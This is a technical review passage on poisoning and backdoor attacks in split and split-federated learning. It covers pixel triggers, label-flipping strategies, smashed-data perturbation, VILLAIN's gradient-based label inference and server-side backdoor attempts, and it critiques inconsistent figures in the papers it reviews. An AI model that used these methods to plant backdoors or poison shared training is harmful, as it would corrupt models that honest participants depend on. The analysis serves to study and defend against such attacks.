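A backdoor needs a feature that the network can easily learn and that rarely occurs by accident. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of federated learning on drawings, each malicious client takes 20% of its training samples, all from classes other than "donut", and turns 32 pixels white in the bottom-right corner of each. The pattern is a 4 × 4 square with two-pixel bands above it and to its left, which make it unlikely to coincide with a natural stroke. The client then relabels these drawings "donut", so it also poisons labels.

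The network learns the trigger because the white pattern is the only feature of these drawings that reliably predicts their "donut" label. A triggered picture of a house still has all the features of a house, and the network learns from clean pictures to associate those features with "house".

In *Federated Art Chase*, clients train only the last part of the model, and the network that turns drawings into features stays frozen. The trigger can therefore work only if it already changes the features this network produces. In SL, the client-side layers are also trained, so they can learn to strengthen the trigger's effect on the smashed data sent to the server. In SFL, merging these layers with those of honest clients would dilute this adaptation.

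Unlike subtle clean-label poisoning, client-side backdoors have direct tests in split training. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, proposed a defence against them, and Sheybani and colleagues measured their effect without a defence while evaluating ZORRO. They used U-shaped SL with clients taking turns. By default, two of ten clients were malicious and poisoned 75% of their data, which would be 15% of all training records if the clients held equal amounts. (The settings for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet differed.)

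The table gives the results, ordered by accuracy loss. Forest Cover Type consists of tabular data, and the other datasets are images.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.65% | 84.67% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.63% | 70.56% | 93.29% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.36% | 58.50% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.11% | 47.04% | 99.98% |
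| MNIST | 99.29% | 67.72% | 100.00% |
| Forest Cover Type | 99.79% | 45.37% | 87.40% |

The backdoor worked on every dataset, but it often failed the paper's own requirement that an attack leave ordinary accuracy roughly intact. The two-point loss on Fashion-MNIST might go unnoticed, but losses of 32 points on MNIST and 54 on Forest Cover Type would be noticed. The loss also depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time against VGG11 with no loss of accuracy, while the much smaller MicronNet lost about 15 points.

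These results can't be attributed to altered inputs alone, because the threat model also lets the attacker change its labels and training procedure and tamper directly with its head and tail. The same trigger might be weaker in SFL, where averaging would dilute its effect.

The attack was also weaker when clients' data differed. Sheybani and colleagues varied the similarity of clients' CIFAR-10 data on a scale where 1.0 means identically distributed. At 1.0, the attack succeeded 88.80% of the time, and accuracy was only about a point below that of a hypothetical defence that always removes poisoned models. At 0.4, attack success fell to 58.43%, and accuracy was 17.87%, compared with 36.24% for the hypothetical defence. This larger loss of accuracy would also have made the attack easier to notice.

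The exact percentages warrant some caution. The second experiment's setting of 0.8 is the default used for the table above, yet attack success on CIFAR-10 was 80.41% instead of 93.29%. Sheybani and colleagues say their results varied slightly because they used two machines with different library versions, but a 13-point difference is too large to call slight.

Attack success can also be high without a backdoor. On MNIST, ZORRO removed every poisoned model, but the final models still assigned an average of 36.99% of triggered images to the attacker's class. The average was high because of one of the three runs. Sheybani and colleagues think the trigger made a clean model predict one particular digit, which happened to be the attacker's target. A trigger that covers part of a small image can have this effect without any poisoning, so a fair test also has to apply the trigger to models trained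 without an attack.

For vertical SL, *ProtoGuard-SL* describes BadVFL, an attack that places imperceptible triggers in a client's local data. A client without labels has to infer which records belong to its chosen class, and *SecureSplit* assumes the client has a small labelled dataset to help it do so. A backdoor planted only in those records leaves every label correct, which is the closest that research on split training has come to clean-label poisoning.

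## Label poisoning: changing the answers

A malicious client that poisons labels runs its true inputs through its layers and sends correct smashed data, but pairs it with wrong answers.

### How a false label changes the gradients

In the two-class toy model, a false label reversed the sign of every gradient, but with more classes it reverses only some of them. Most classifiers use softmax to turn their final scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each score is then the probability of that class, minus 1 if that class is the label.

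Suppose a client sends smashed data from a picture of a cat, and the server computes probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. With the label "cat", the gradients for the three scores are −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, so training raises the cat score and lowers the other two. With the label "dog", the gradients are +0.7, −0.8 and +0.1, so training raises the dog score and lowers the other two. The server backpropagates these gradients through its layers and sends the result to the client, which continues backpropagation through its own layers. Both halves of the network therefore shift towards classifying the picture as a dog.

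The false label doesn't alter that round's smashed data, which the client has already computed. A server that examined only smashed data would find nothing wrong until later rounds, after the false gradient has changed the client's weights.

A false label has more influence on a record that the model already classifies well. If a two-class model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, a true label produces a gradient of −0.01 and a false one +0.99, so it takes 99 correctly labeled copies of the record to cancel one mislabeled copy. But this influence is limited. If 80% of the copies carry the right label, the average gradient reaches zero when the probability of the right answer is 0.8, so the model is less confident but still answers correctly.

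In U-shaped SL, the client computes the loss. If it does so honestly, the server's layers receive the same misleading gradients, but the server cannot compare smashed data with its label, which rules out defences such as TOFD. The client's tail also trains directly on the false labels before it passes to the next client. An attacker who controls the client's software could instead send a false gradient of any size, so label flipping here is mainly useful to someone who can edit only the training records.

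Honest labelling mistakes change the gradients in the same way, so a server that finds wrong labels cannot assume that the client is malicious. Hafezi Kafshgari, Hadizadeh and Saeedi (2026) point out in *SplitFed-CL* that differences in label quality between clients can significantly degrade SFL models that outline structures in medical images.

### Three ways to choose the false label

Ismail and Shukla proposed three label-flipping strategies for SFL in 2023. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025), the journal version by the same two researchers, describes them in more detail.

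- Targeted flipping changes the labels of one source class to one target class and leaves the rest alone.
- Untargeted flipping replaces labels at random or gives every record the same label. The experiments used the single-label version.
- Distance-based flipping also starts from a source class, but takes the new label from the training sample that is most distant from the source image.

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose each image has only two pixels and a client holds a 1 with brightness values (0, 1), a 3 with (3, 1), a 5 with (4, 4) and a 7 with (1, 1). The distances from the 1 to the 3, the 5 and the 7 are 3, 5 and 1 respectively, so the client relabels the 1 as a 5, the farthest digit. The table shows each strategy on a client with five images, including a second 1 that is also farthest from the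 5.

| Strategy | Labels the client sends |
|---|---|
| None (true labels) | 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Targeted, from 1 to 7 | 7, 7, 3, 5, 7 |
| Untargeted, at random | 4, 0, 8, 2, 3 |
| Untargeted, everything to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Distance-based, source class 1 | 5, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| Targeted as printed in the 2023 algorithm, from 1 to 7 | 7, 7, 1, 1, 1 |

The last row comes from a contradiction in the 2023 paper. The text says targeted flipping leaves all other classes unchanged, but the printed algorithm has an "else" line that gives every other record the label of the source class. An attack that follows the algorithm therefore changes all of a malicious client's labels. The 2025 journal version again says only the source class changes, and it reports the same accuracies as the 2023 paper. If the original experiments used the printed algorithm, the 2025 results have the same problem.

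The distance-based strategy is also somewhat unclear. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla say it chooses one target class for the whole source class, but their worked example compares a single image with the others and relabels that image. If each image gets its own most distant label, images from one source class could end up with different false labels.

The strategy is meant to replace a label with its opposite, such as "disease has occurred" with "disease has not occurred". But with two classes there is only one possible false label, so measuring distance doesn't help choose it. With more classes, pixel distance is a crude guide to which label is the opposite. A handwritten 1 uses little ink, for example, so the image farthest from it may simply be one with thick strokes.

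### Results on digits and heartbeats

Ismail and Shukla tested the strategies on two datasets. For MNIST, they divided 60,000 training images equally among ten clients and used a network of ten dense layers, with two or four on the client side. The second dataset contained 26,490 heartbeat samples of five types from electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database. They divided half of these among five clients for training and used a network of four convolutional and two dense layers, with two or three on the client side. In each test, 20% or 40% of the clients were malicious, which meant one or two clients for the heartbeat data.

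The paper reports relative drops in accuracy, so a fall from 88.87% to 33.87% appears as a drop of 61.89%, although the accuracy loss is 55 percentage points. Five of the 24 drops also don't match the accuracies printed beside them. The table below gives the loss in points, calculated from the accuracies. (One of these, printed as 06.09, is evidently 96.09.)

| Dataset and client-side layers | Accuracy without attack | Malicious clients | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
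|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 96.46% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 96.46% | 40% | 6.60 | 5.11 | 5.69 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 96.54% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 96.54% | 40% | 10.48 | 5.96 | 7.98 |
| ECG, 2 layers | 88.87% | 20% | 1.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ECG, 2 layers | 88.87% | 40% | 55.00 | 5.68 | 12.20 |
| ECG, 3 layers | 88.89% | 20% | 13.89 | 1.47 | 9.12 |
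| ECG, 3 layers | 88.89% | 40% | 62.39 | 6.27 | 13.43 |

When 20% of clients were malicious, no attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by even two percentage points. At 40%, most of the drops in accuracy were several times larger, and the untargeted attack ruined the heartbeat classifier.

The balance between true and false labels may explain part of this jump. Suppose a share *a* of the clients gives every record the same label, all clients hold similar data, and the network fits the resulting mixture of labels accurately. The network then misclassifies a record if, without the attack, the true class would have led the attacker's class by less than *a*/(1 − *a*) in probability. With 20% malicious clients the threshold is 0.25, so only uncertain records are at risk. With 40% it is 0.67, and at 50% it reaches 1, so every record is at risk. A good digit classifier gives most images a lead larger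 than 0.67, whereas the heartbeat model was less accurate even without the attack. Still, a loss of 55 points would require more than half of the heartbeats to fall below the threshold, which seems high for a model with 89% accuracy. Instability during training may have added to the loss.

The untargeted attack did the most damage in seven of the eight settings, but it also changed many more labels if targeted flipping worked as the text describes. On MNIST with 40% malicious clients, the untargeted attack gives all their records one label, which changes about 36% of all training labels, while targeted flipping changes about 4%. If targeted flipping followed the printed algorithm instead, it changed 40% and was not a small, selective change.

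The results for individual digits suggest that it did follow the algorithm. With two client-side layers, the targeted attack reduced precision for the digit 1 (the share of images classified as 1 that really are 1s) from 0.98 to 0.61. There are about 1,000 test images per digit, so the model must have mistaken roughly 630 other images for 1s. These errors were spread over many digits, as they would be if the malicious clients had relabelled all other digits as 1. If they had all come from one digit, the model's recall for that digit (the share of its images that the model recognises) would have been below 0.40, but recall was at least 0.82 for every digit. The errors were also spread across classes in the heartbeat data, where recall fell by at least 36 points in three of the five categories.

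This evidence isn't conclusive, because the figures might combine runs with different source classes. The per-class tables also contain errors. Under the untargeted attack on MNIST, each digit's recall is the same at both cut layers, but the reported accuracies are 89.86% and 86.06%. Accuracy is the average recall weighted by class size, so these figures can't all be right if the test images were the same.

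In the heartbeat tests, the untargeted attack gave many records the same false label, category 3. With two client-side layers, the model then assigned most heartbeats to that category, so the category's recall rose from 0.50 to 0.97 while its precision fell from 0.40 to 0.10. With three client-side layers, the model recognised only 1% of the heartbeats in category 2. Category 3 is an odd choice, however, since Ismail and Shukla say they used the class with the highest test accuracy and this one had the lowest recall.

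All twelve comparisons between the two cut layers show a larger loss with more layers on the client side. Ismail and Shukla attribute this to the attacker having more room to act. But an attacker who changes only labels doesn't tamper with those layers, so the cause must be how they train and merge. The malicious client's layers may move further in the wrong direction between merges than the server's layers do. Ismail and Shukla tried only two cuts per dataset and gave no range across repeated runs, so the results don't establish a general rule about where to cut.

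They also state that accuracy falls even with 10% malicious clients, but their results cover only 20% and 40%, and a 10% share is impossible with five clients.

### The earlier SplitFed study and two figures from a survey

Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta (2023) used the 10% setting in an earlier study, *Data Poisoning Attack by Label Flipping on SplitFed Learning*, first presented in 2022. In three experiments, they found that 10% malicious participants could drastically reduce accuracy, and that untargeted flipping did more damage than targeted flipping. They also found that SFLV1, which averages the server-side updates, resisted targeted attacks better than SFLV2 in most cases.

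In their survey, Shabbir and colleagues cite this study as finding that 10% malicious clients reduced class recall by 12.58% on CIFAR-10, and that 50% reduced it by up to 47.31%. The study concerns split federated learning (SFL), not ordinary federated learning. Its abstract contains neither figure, and the survey doesn't specify which class or which version of SFL the figures refer to, or whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points.

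Even if the survey's recall losses are in percentage points, they correspond to much smaller losses of overall accuracy. With ten equally common classes, and if the other classes are unaffected, a 12.58-point drop in one class's recall lowers accuracy by about 1.3 points, and a 47.31-point drop lowers it by about 4.7. The survey's figures therefore don't conflict with the small losses that Ismail and Shukla found for targeted flipping.

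### Choosing the most damaging labels

All three strategies choose labels by simple rules, without calculating how much harm each change would do. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who makes that calculation. In their setting, workers contribute gradients for one complete model, unlike in split learning. The attacker can see all of the model's weights and gradients in every round, but can change only a limited number of labels and can't alter the inputs.

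Their method first calculates how an honest update would change each class's score for every record the attacker controls. The most damaging false label is the one whose score the honest update would lower most, because training on that label pushes the score back up. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the honest update would raise the cat score by 0.3, lower the dog score by 0.1 and lower the truck score by 0.4. The best false label is "truck", with a value to the attacker of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the best false label for another picture has a value of only 0.2 and the attacker can change only one label, it changes the label on the cat picture.

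El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that for softmax regression, a single-layer classifier, this choice turns the combined gradient as far as possible against the honest one in each round when the server averages the gradients. This doesn't guarantee the lowest accuracy at the end of training, which also depends on later rounds.

They tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with softmax regression and a two-layer network, and averaged the results over six runs. The attack generally reduced accuracy more than randomly flipping the same number of labels. They report that changing 5% of labels could be enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable.

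For a fixed number of flipped labels, the attack was often more harmful when the attacker could choose from more records. This suggests that several malicious clients each changing a few carefully chosen labels could do more damage than one client changing all of its labels.

The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where it did almost as much damage as Little-is-Enough, an attack that submits false gradients directly. The trimmed-mean result is less impressive because, in most runs of the comparison attack, the rule couldn't have removed all the malicious values. It removed 10% of the values at each end, while the share of malicious workers went up to 45%.

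Limiting the size of updates would not help much either. With normalised inputs, the malicious gradients were on average less than 3% larger than the honest ones, because they came from real records with permissible labels.

A client in ordinary SL or SFL couldn't apply this method directly because the server holds the final layer and the client never sees its weights. U-shaped SL is more exposed because the client holds both the last layer and the inputs to it, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that a deeper network can be treated as softmax regression on those inputs. The client would still need the honest gradient, but it could estimate this from its own correctly labelled records.

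## Smashed-data poisoning: changing what crosses the cut

Smashed-data poisoning is possible only when a network is split between two parties, whereas inputs and labels can also be corrupted when the whole network trains on one machine. The client sends the server altered numbers in place of *z*, its real smashed data, along with the true label. The server can't recompute *z*, so unless it filters what it receives, it trains on numbers that the client's model never produced.

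### How the change reaches layers the client cannot access

The first layer on the server usually multiplies the smashed data by a set of weights. During backpropagation, the server computes an error signal for each output of that layer. The gradient for each weight is the error signal of the output that weight feeds times the smashed-data value it multiplies, and the client chooses all of the smashed-data values.

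Suppose the honest smashed data is (2, 0, 1) and the error signal for one output is 0.5. The gradients for the three weights feeding that output are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the record doesn't change the second weight. If the client sends (2, 10, 1) instead and the error signal stays the same, the second weight gets a gradient of 5. In practice the error signal would also change, because the prediction changes. But the client has still forced an update to a weight that the honest record would not have changed, and it has some control over the size of that update. It has less direct control over deeper layers, because their inputs depend on the smashed data only through the layers in between.

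The server then returns the gradient for the smashed data it received, and the client applies this gradient to the layers that produced *z*. If the client adds the same δz every time, the gradient is correct for the altered output, so it trains those layers to make *z* + δz easy to classify. The layers therefore learn to cancel the perturbation.

In a simple example, a client computes *z* = *x* + *b*, with *b* starting at 0, and the server's single weight stays fixed at 1. Half the records have *x* = 1 and label 1, and the other half have *x* = −1 and label 0. For an honest client, the gradients from the two kinds of record cancel and *b* stays at 0. A client that subtracts 2 from its smashed data gets an average gradient of −0.34 for *b*. This raises *b*, and if the client trained alone, *b* would keep rising until it reached 2 and offset the subtraction.

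If this client is one of five with equal amounts of data, and the fed server averages their weights, *b* settles at about 0.37. All the honest clients receive that offset in their client-side model, so the full model now assigns a record with *x* = −0.2 to class 1. The offset is much smaller than 2 because the honest clients' updates keep pulling *b* back.

A client might instead replace *z* with numbers unrelated to its input. The returned gradient is then useless to the client, because changing its weights would not change what it sends. Applying the gradient anyway could move the layers in a harmful or a harmless direction. To keep the attack out of the shared layers, the client can ignore the gradient and submit the weights it received at the start of the round. With five equal clients, this only reduces the merged change by about a fifth.

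### Smash poisoning

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy needs to know which way to push *z*. The gradient that the server returns gives this direction, because moving *z* a short distance along it raises the loss. An honest client uses the same gradient to reduce the loss.

The client receives the gradient only after sending its smashed data, so smash poisoning, as *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes it, relies on gradients from earlier rounds. A simple version would save one of these gradients, multiply it by a step size and add it to the new *z*. The saved gradient becomes less accurate as both halves of the network change, so it is more useful late in training, when the weights change slowly.

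Raising the loss doesn't necessarily harm the model. In the toy model from earlier sections, with *x*, *w*, *v* and *y* all equal to 1, the server returns a gradient of −0.269. The table shows what happens if the client adds a multiple of that gradient to the same *z* in the next round. It ignores the small changes in the weights.

| Step size | Smashed data sent | Loss | Gradient for the server's weight |
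|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.39 | −0.238 |
| 5 | −0.345 | 0.88 | +0.202 |

With a step size of 1, the loss rises but the server's weight still moves in the right direction, though slightly more slowly. The server is learning from a harder example with a correct label. Adversarial training deliberately uses similar small changes that raise the loss to make a network more robust. The attack does harm in the last row, where the change is large enough that fitting the false smashed data conflicts with fitting the honest data.

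In *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, Wu and colleagues tested smash poisoning on four datasets from different domains, both alone and in combinations they call DatasetSmash, LabelSmash and WeightSmash. In their abstract, they name some of the disruptive attacks, but not dataset poisoning or smash poisoning alone. Smash poisoning alone could still be one of the disruptive attacks they don't name, but the abstract offers little evidence that altering only the smashed data is a powerful attack.

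Wu and colleagues also don't specify there which changes to the number of clients, the bottleneck size or the split type make SFL more robust, and the likely direction isn't obvious for all three.

Adding honest clients dilutes the influence of an attacker who controls a fixed number of clients. Adding clients doesn't have this effect if the attacker's share stays at 20%, as it does in many experiments.

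A narrower bottleneck gives the attacker fewer numbers to alter, but each number carries more of the information about the record, so altering one may do more damage. In 2022, Khan and colleagues left perturbed smashed data for future work. They expected the dimension of the cut layer to "most certainly" affect the attack but didn't predict how.

"Split type" could refer to the position of the cut or to a form such as U-shaped SL. With a later cut, the client sends features closer to the final answer, and fewer server-side layers remain to correct an error in them. However, the attacker also has fewer server-side weights to corrupt.

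### Why plain averaging lost nothing on MNIST

In Xie and Lyu's MNIST test, with two of ten clients malicious, smashed-data poisoning alone had no measurable effect under plain federated averaging. Accuracy was 96.90% both with and without the attack, even though Xie and Lyu describe smashed data as the primary medium for poisoning attacks in SFL.

The table gives their results for this attack under six aggregation rules. Bulyan combines a selection rule such as Krum with trimming, and SparseFed limits the size of updates and applies only part of the merged result.

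| Aggregation rule | No attack | Smashed-data poisoning | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 96.90% | 96.90% | 0.00 |
| Bulyan | 96.85% | 96.82% | 0.03 |
| Trimmed mean | 97.61% | 94.88% | 2.73 |
| Krum | 96.66% | 71.62% | 25.04 |
| Median | 93.84% | 68.57% | 25.27 |
| SparseFed | 96.65% | 20.06% | 76.59 |

Three of the rules meant to protect the model did far worse than plain averaging, which has no protection. Xie and Lyu don't explain this or report the size of δz, so the explanations below are inferences.

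The simplest explanation is that the perturbation was small and the eight honest clients outweighed it. This fits the results for federated averaging, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. But a negligible perturbation should not have caused a 25-point drop under the median and Krum, or ruined the model under SparseFed.

A better explanation is that the labels were correct, so if the false smashed data lies far from any honest data, the server-side model can learn it as an extra group of examples without changing how it treats the honest ones. The extra group doesn't matter after training, because a clean client-side model doesn't produce such values from the test images. Large networks have plenty of capacity for this, especially on an easy task like MNIST. This would fit the isolated clusters of poisoned samples that Xie and Lyu observed.

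This could also explain why Krum did badly. Whenever Krum chooses a malicious client's update, the server-side model learns only from false smashed data in that step. Krum might choose such an update fairly often, because a client whose false data the model already fits well would send small, unremarkable gradients. The median's poor result is harder to explain, because with only two malicious clients in ten, the median for each weight always stays within the range of the honest values. Repeated small errors in the same direction may still have added up.

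The batch normalisation in ResNet-18 may also have helped under plain averaging. It rescales each feature by its mean and spread over a batch of records, so it could have removed part of the attacker's shift if all the smashed data in a batch were shifted by the same amount.

The two averages match to the second decimal place, which could also be a reporting error. But the match could be real, since Bulyan's accuracy also barely changed.

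Input poisoning did more damage in the same test, reducing accuracy to 10.12% under plain averaging. A client could have sent the server exactly the same numbers by altering its smashed data instead. So the attacker must either have chosen a much more harmful change when it altered the inputs, or have done most of the damage through the client-side layers, which train on the false inputs and are then merged into everyone's model.

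The zero loss comes from one easy dataset and one unspecified perturbation, so it may not be typical of smashed-data poisoning. When Wan and colleagues altered only the smashed data in a test of their combined attack, MISA, the loss on CIFAR-10 was between 4.57 and 5.90 points under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. This loss is modest, and under Krum and the median it is much smaller than the one Xie and Lyu found, so the two studies evidently tested quite different perturbations.

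### VILLAIN: a backdoor without labels

An extra group of examples that the server learns without disturbing the rest becomes harmful if someone uses it later, as a backdoor attacker intends to. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on vertical SL.

The attacker is one participant, for example an online shop that helps a bank predict which customers will default. It has its own features for every record and knows one record that belongs to its target class, but it has no other labels and no access to the server-side model. Because the server attaches the labels, adding a trigger to a record of another class would teach the server to link the trigger to that class instead. The attacker therefore has to find other records of the target class first.

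The attacker identifies records in the target class by comparing returned gradients. Suppose the target class is "will repay" and the attacker wants to test a certain customer. It first sends the customer's real smashed data and notes the size of the returned gradient. The next time that customer comes up in training, it instead sends the smashed data of a record it already knows is in the target class. If the customer also belongs to that class, the substitute fits the server's label and the gradient stays small. If not, the prediction is wrong and the gradient is much larger. To limit the number of swaps, the attacker trains a small classifier to pick the most likely candidates. In the default tests, between 90% and 96% of the records it selected did belong to the target class.

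In the poisoning stage, the attacker adds a pattern to the smashed data of some of these records. It places the pattern on the values that vary most from record to record, where the server is less likely to detect it. The server learns to associate the pattern with the target class. When the system is in use, the attacker adds the pattern to the smashed data of any record it wants the server to misclassify.

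Bai and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets and two financial ones. Each of the two participants held half the features, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the smashed data it sent. Average success over five runs ranged from 92.79% on ImageNette, a set of photographs, to 100% on MNIST and on credit data. Success hardly depended on the architecture of the server-side model, staying above 90% on every dataset with three to seven layers on the server.

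The attack's success depended on both finding the right records and the design of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 98.68% to 16.93% when Bai and colleagues kept the additive trigger but chose records with an older inference method, which was right only 19% of the time. With their own record selection and a conventional trigger that overwrites values with a fixed pattern, success was 23.66%.

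Bai and colleagues state that the attack lowers accuracy on clean data by less than 1%. Their results mostly support this, but in one comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 79.26% to 77.74%. Accuracy rose slightly on several datasets, so random variation between runs probably accounts for much of the difference.

Altered smashed data accounts for only part of the attack's success. The attacker also raises the learning rate of its own layers during the earlier, normal phase of training, so that the server relies more on the attacker's features. This affects the client-side weights and is itself a deviation from the agreed procedure.

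The attack weakened as more participants joined. The table shows success rates for the datasets that Bai and colleagues divided among up to 16 participants, always with one attacker. They generated the last dataset from the statistics of real financial data.

| Dataset | 2 participants | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.86% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68% | 98.57% | 65.59% | 23.57% |
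| CINIC-10 | 99.55% | 84.98% | 59.12% | 37.32% |
| ImageNette | 92.79% | 80.64% | 62.19% | 36.89% |
| Simulated financial data | 98.14% | 95.14% | 88.53% | 69.17% |

Bai and colleagues say that success remains high with up to eight participants. This is true for MNIST and the simulated data but overstates the results for the other three datasets, where success had fallen to between 59% and 66%. They attribute the decline to the attacker's smaller share of the combined smashed data, which is one-sixteenth in the last column. The attacker also got worse at identifying records of its target class. On CIFAR-10, the share it identified correctly fell from 96% to 65%, so it was adding the trigger to many records with the wrong label.

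The attacker in the main tests sent 64 values per record, and success remained high on all six datasets when the trigger covered at least 16 of them. This suggests that an attacker needs to alter more than a few values, but vertical SL differs too much from SFL for the result to settle what Wu and colleagues found about bottlenecks.

Two or three large companies are a realistic group for vertical SL, so the decline with 16 participants is less reassuring than it would be for SFL. The attacker must also take part at prediction time, so a shop that left the partnership after training could no longer send the trigger.

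### Trigger vectors and trigger layers

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes two other attacks in which a client without labels alters its smashed data. In one, by He and colleagues, the attacker starts with a few records it knows belong to the target class. It finds the region where their smashed data is densest, takes a typical vector from that region and injects it repeatedly during training. To attack a prediction, it replaces its entire smashed data with this vector. This discards the record's own features, which VILLAIN keeps beneath its trigger.

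PPoison uses its switchable layer instead of a fixed pattern. The attacker trains the layer with a local surrogate classifier, which stands in for the server-side model that the attacker can't access. The layer learns to turn the smashed data of any input into data that the surrogate assigns to the chosen class, and the server-side model should then misclassify it the same way.

The survey calls this a backdoor but doesn't explain how much the server-side model learns from the transformed data during training. If the model learns nothing from that data, PPoison is closer to an adversarial attack on a finished model than to poisoning, and it would work only to the extent that the surrogate resembles the real server-side model. If the attacker switches the layer on during training, the server can learn the connection, and the surrogate doesn't need to be as accurate. The survey gives no success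 rates that could help decide between these readings.

### The attempt that failed

In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) also tried to plant a backdoor by feeding altered smashed data to a server-side model, and mostly failed. Their attacker was the server and all the clients were honest, so the study isn't strictly about malicious clients, but it is a useful comparison because the altered data entered the network at the same point.

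Tajalli and colleagues tried two methods of making the finished network assign any image with an 8 × 8 pixel pattern to class 0. The attacker controlled the server-side model, held all the labels, knew the architecture of the clients' layers and had its own data from the same distribution. The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three networks, three cut positions and up to seven clients.

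In the more elaborate method, the attacker trained two copies of the whole network on its own data, one clean and one with the backdoor. It fed clean images to the clean copy and the same images with the pattern to the other, and collected the smashed data from both. It then trained an autoencoder on these pairs to convert clean smashed data into its backdoored counterpart. During the real training, the attacker passed half of the clients' smashed data through the autoencoder before it reached the server-side model. The attack barely changed accuracy on clean images, but its success rate was close to zero in most settings.

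The other method added a surrogate client on the server's side, which ran poisoned images through its own copy of the client layers. The server combined the surrogate's loss with that of an honest client. The attack's success rate reached 100% in the best case on MNIST. It usually failed on the other two datasets, although it reached 78.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.7% on CIFAR-10 with one of the networks. Even on MNIST, the best result with a smaller 4 × 4 pattern was 30%.

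Tajalli and colleagues attribute the failure to limits on what the honest clients' layers can learn. The gradient for a client-side weight depends on the gradient the server returns and on the client's own input to that weight. The attacker can influence only the returned gradient. The client still trains on clean images, so its weights never receive the update that an image with the pattern would have produced.

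Suppose the pattern turns a corner pixel white, and that pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every clean image. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for any weight attached to that pixel is the returned gradient times 0, so the client's layers will not learn to respond to the pixel, whatever the server returns. Convolutional layers apply the same weights all over the image, so these weights do change, but in response to what the clean images contain, not to the pattern.

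The same reasoning helps explain the success on MNIST. Convolutional layers preserve much of an image's spatial structure, so a strong pattern can survive a few of them even if they never trained on it. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that enough of the pattern reached the server-side layers to activate the backdoor there. The attack also worked on handwritten letters, which resemble MNIST digits. It still failed on Fashion-MNIST when they reduced the number of classes from ten to five, so the number of classes was apparently not the obstacle.

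### Why one cut-layer backdoor worked and the other did not

The table compares the two studies. The comparison is easier to interpret because *VILLAIN* includes a version in which the attacker puts the trigger in its raw features instead of its smashed data.

| Attack | Attacker | Who held the labels | Where the trigger enters at test time | Layers that must carry it to the server | Attack success |
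|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | Client | Server; the attacker infers them | Smashed data | None | 93–100% |
| VILLAIN with triggers in the inputs | Client | Server; the attacker infers them | The attacker's own inputs | The attacker's | 99–100% on five datasets at trigger size 3, but 47% on CINIC-10 at size 2; 42–99% on ImageNette at sizes 14 to 42 |
| Surrogate client | Server | Attacker | Clients' images | Honest clients' | Up to 100% on MNIST; usually low elsewhere |
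| Autoencoder | Server | Attacker | Clients' images | Honest clients' | Near zero in most settings |

Access to labels can't explain the difference, because the attacker without labels succeeded and the one with all of them mostly failed.

The pixel trigger alone does not explain it either, because VILLAIN also worked with triggers in the inputs, and a trigger of size 3 was enough on five of the six datasets. The main difference between the studies seems to be what the layers carrying the trigger were trained on. In VILLAIN, the attacker's own layers carried the trigger to the server, and they trained on inputs that contained it. In the attack from the server's side, the trigger had to pass through layers that had trained only on clean images.

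It also affected what each study measured. Bai and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the server misclassified smashed data that carried the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues required the whole network, including the honest clients' half, to misclassify an image with the pattern. Their autoencoder may have taught the server-side layers to link its output to class 0, but they didn't send that output to the finished server-side model to check. The near-zero success rate is therefore evidence that the client-side layers didn't learn the trigger, but it doesn't show whether the server-side layers did.

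If the test leaves out images that already belong to class 0, an attack with no effect should have a success rate near zero, because an accurate model that ignores the pattern should assign almost none of the remaining images to class 0. Tajalli and colleagues note that success was mostly below the level of random guessing, and suggest instead that the autoencoder caused the model to unlearn the poisoned data.

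Their argument shows only that the returned gradient can't reproduce the exact update from a poisoned image, so a server might still teach honest clients' layers a trigger through a different update. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes IBAS, in which a malicious server uses some public data to train a model that imitates the client's layers. The server then replaces part of the client's smashed data with poisoned output from this model and changes the labels to match. According to the survey, the resulting gradients plant a backdoor in the client-side model while the main task keeps its accuracy. *Chronic Poisoning*, by Yu, Zeng and colleagues, also investigates backdoors that a server plants.

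A malicious client in SFL normally has the labels for its own records, so it doesn't need VILLAIN's inference stage. It can pair a trigger vector with the label of its choice and teach the server-side model the connection directly, although this also poisons the labels. Using the backdoor later is harder, because a trigger that exists only in smashed data again requires the attacker to take part in the prediction. To let anyone activate the backdoor with an ordinary image, the client must also get the merged client-side model to turn a visible pattern into the trigger vector. It then has to train its own layers on altered inputs or change their weights, and enough of the change has to survive the merge with the honest clients' layers.

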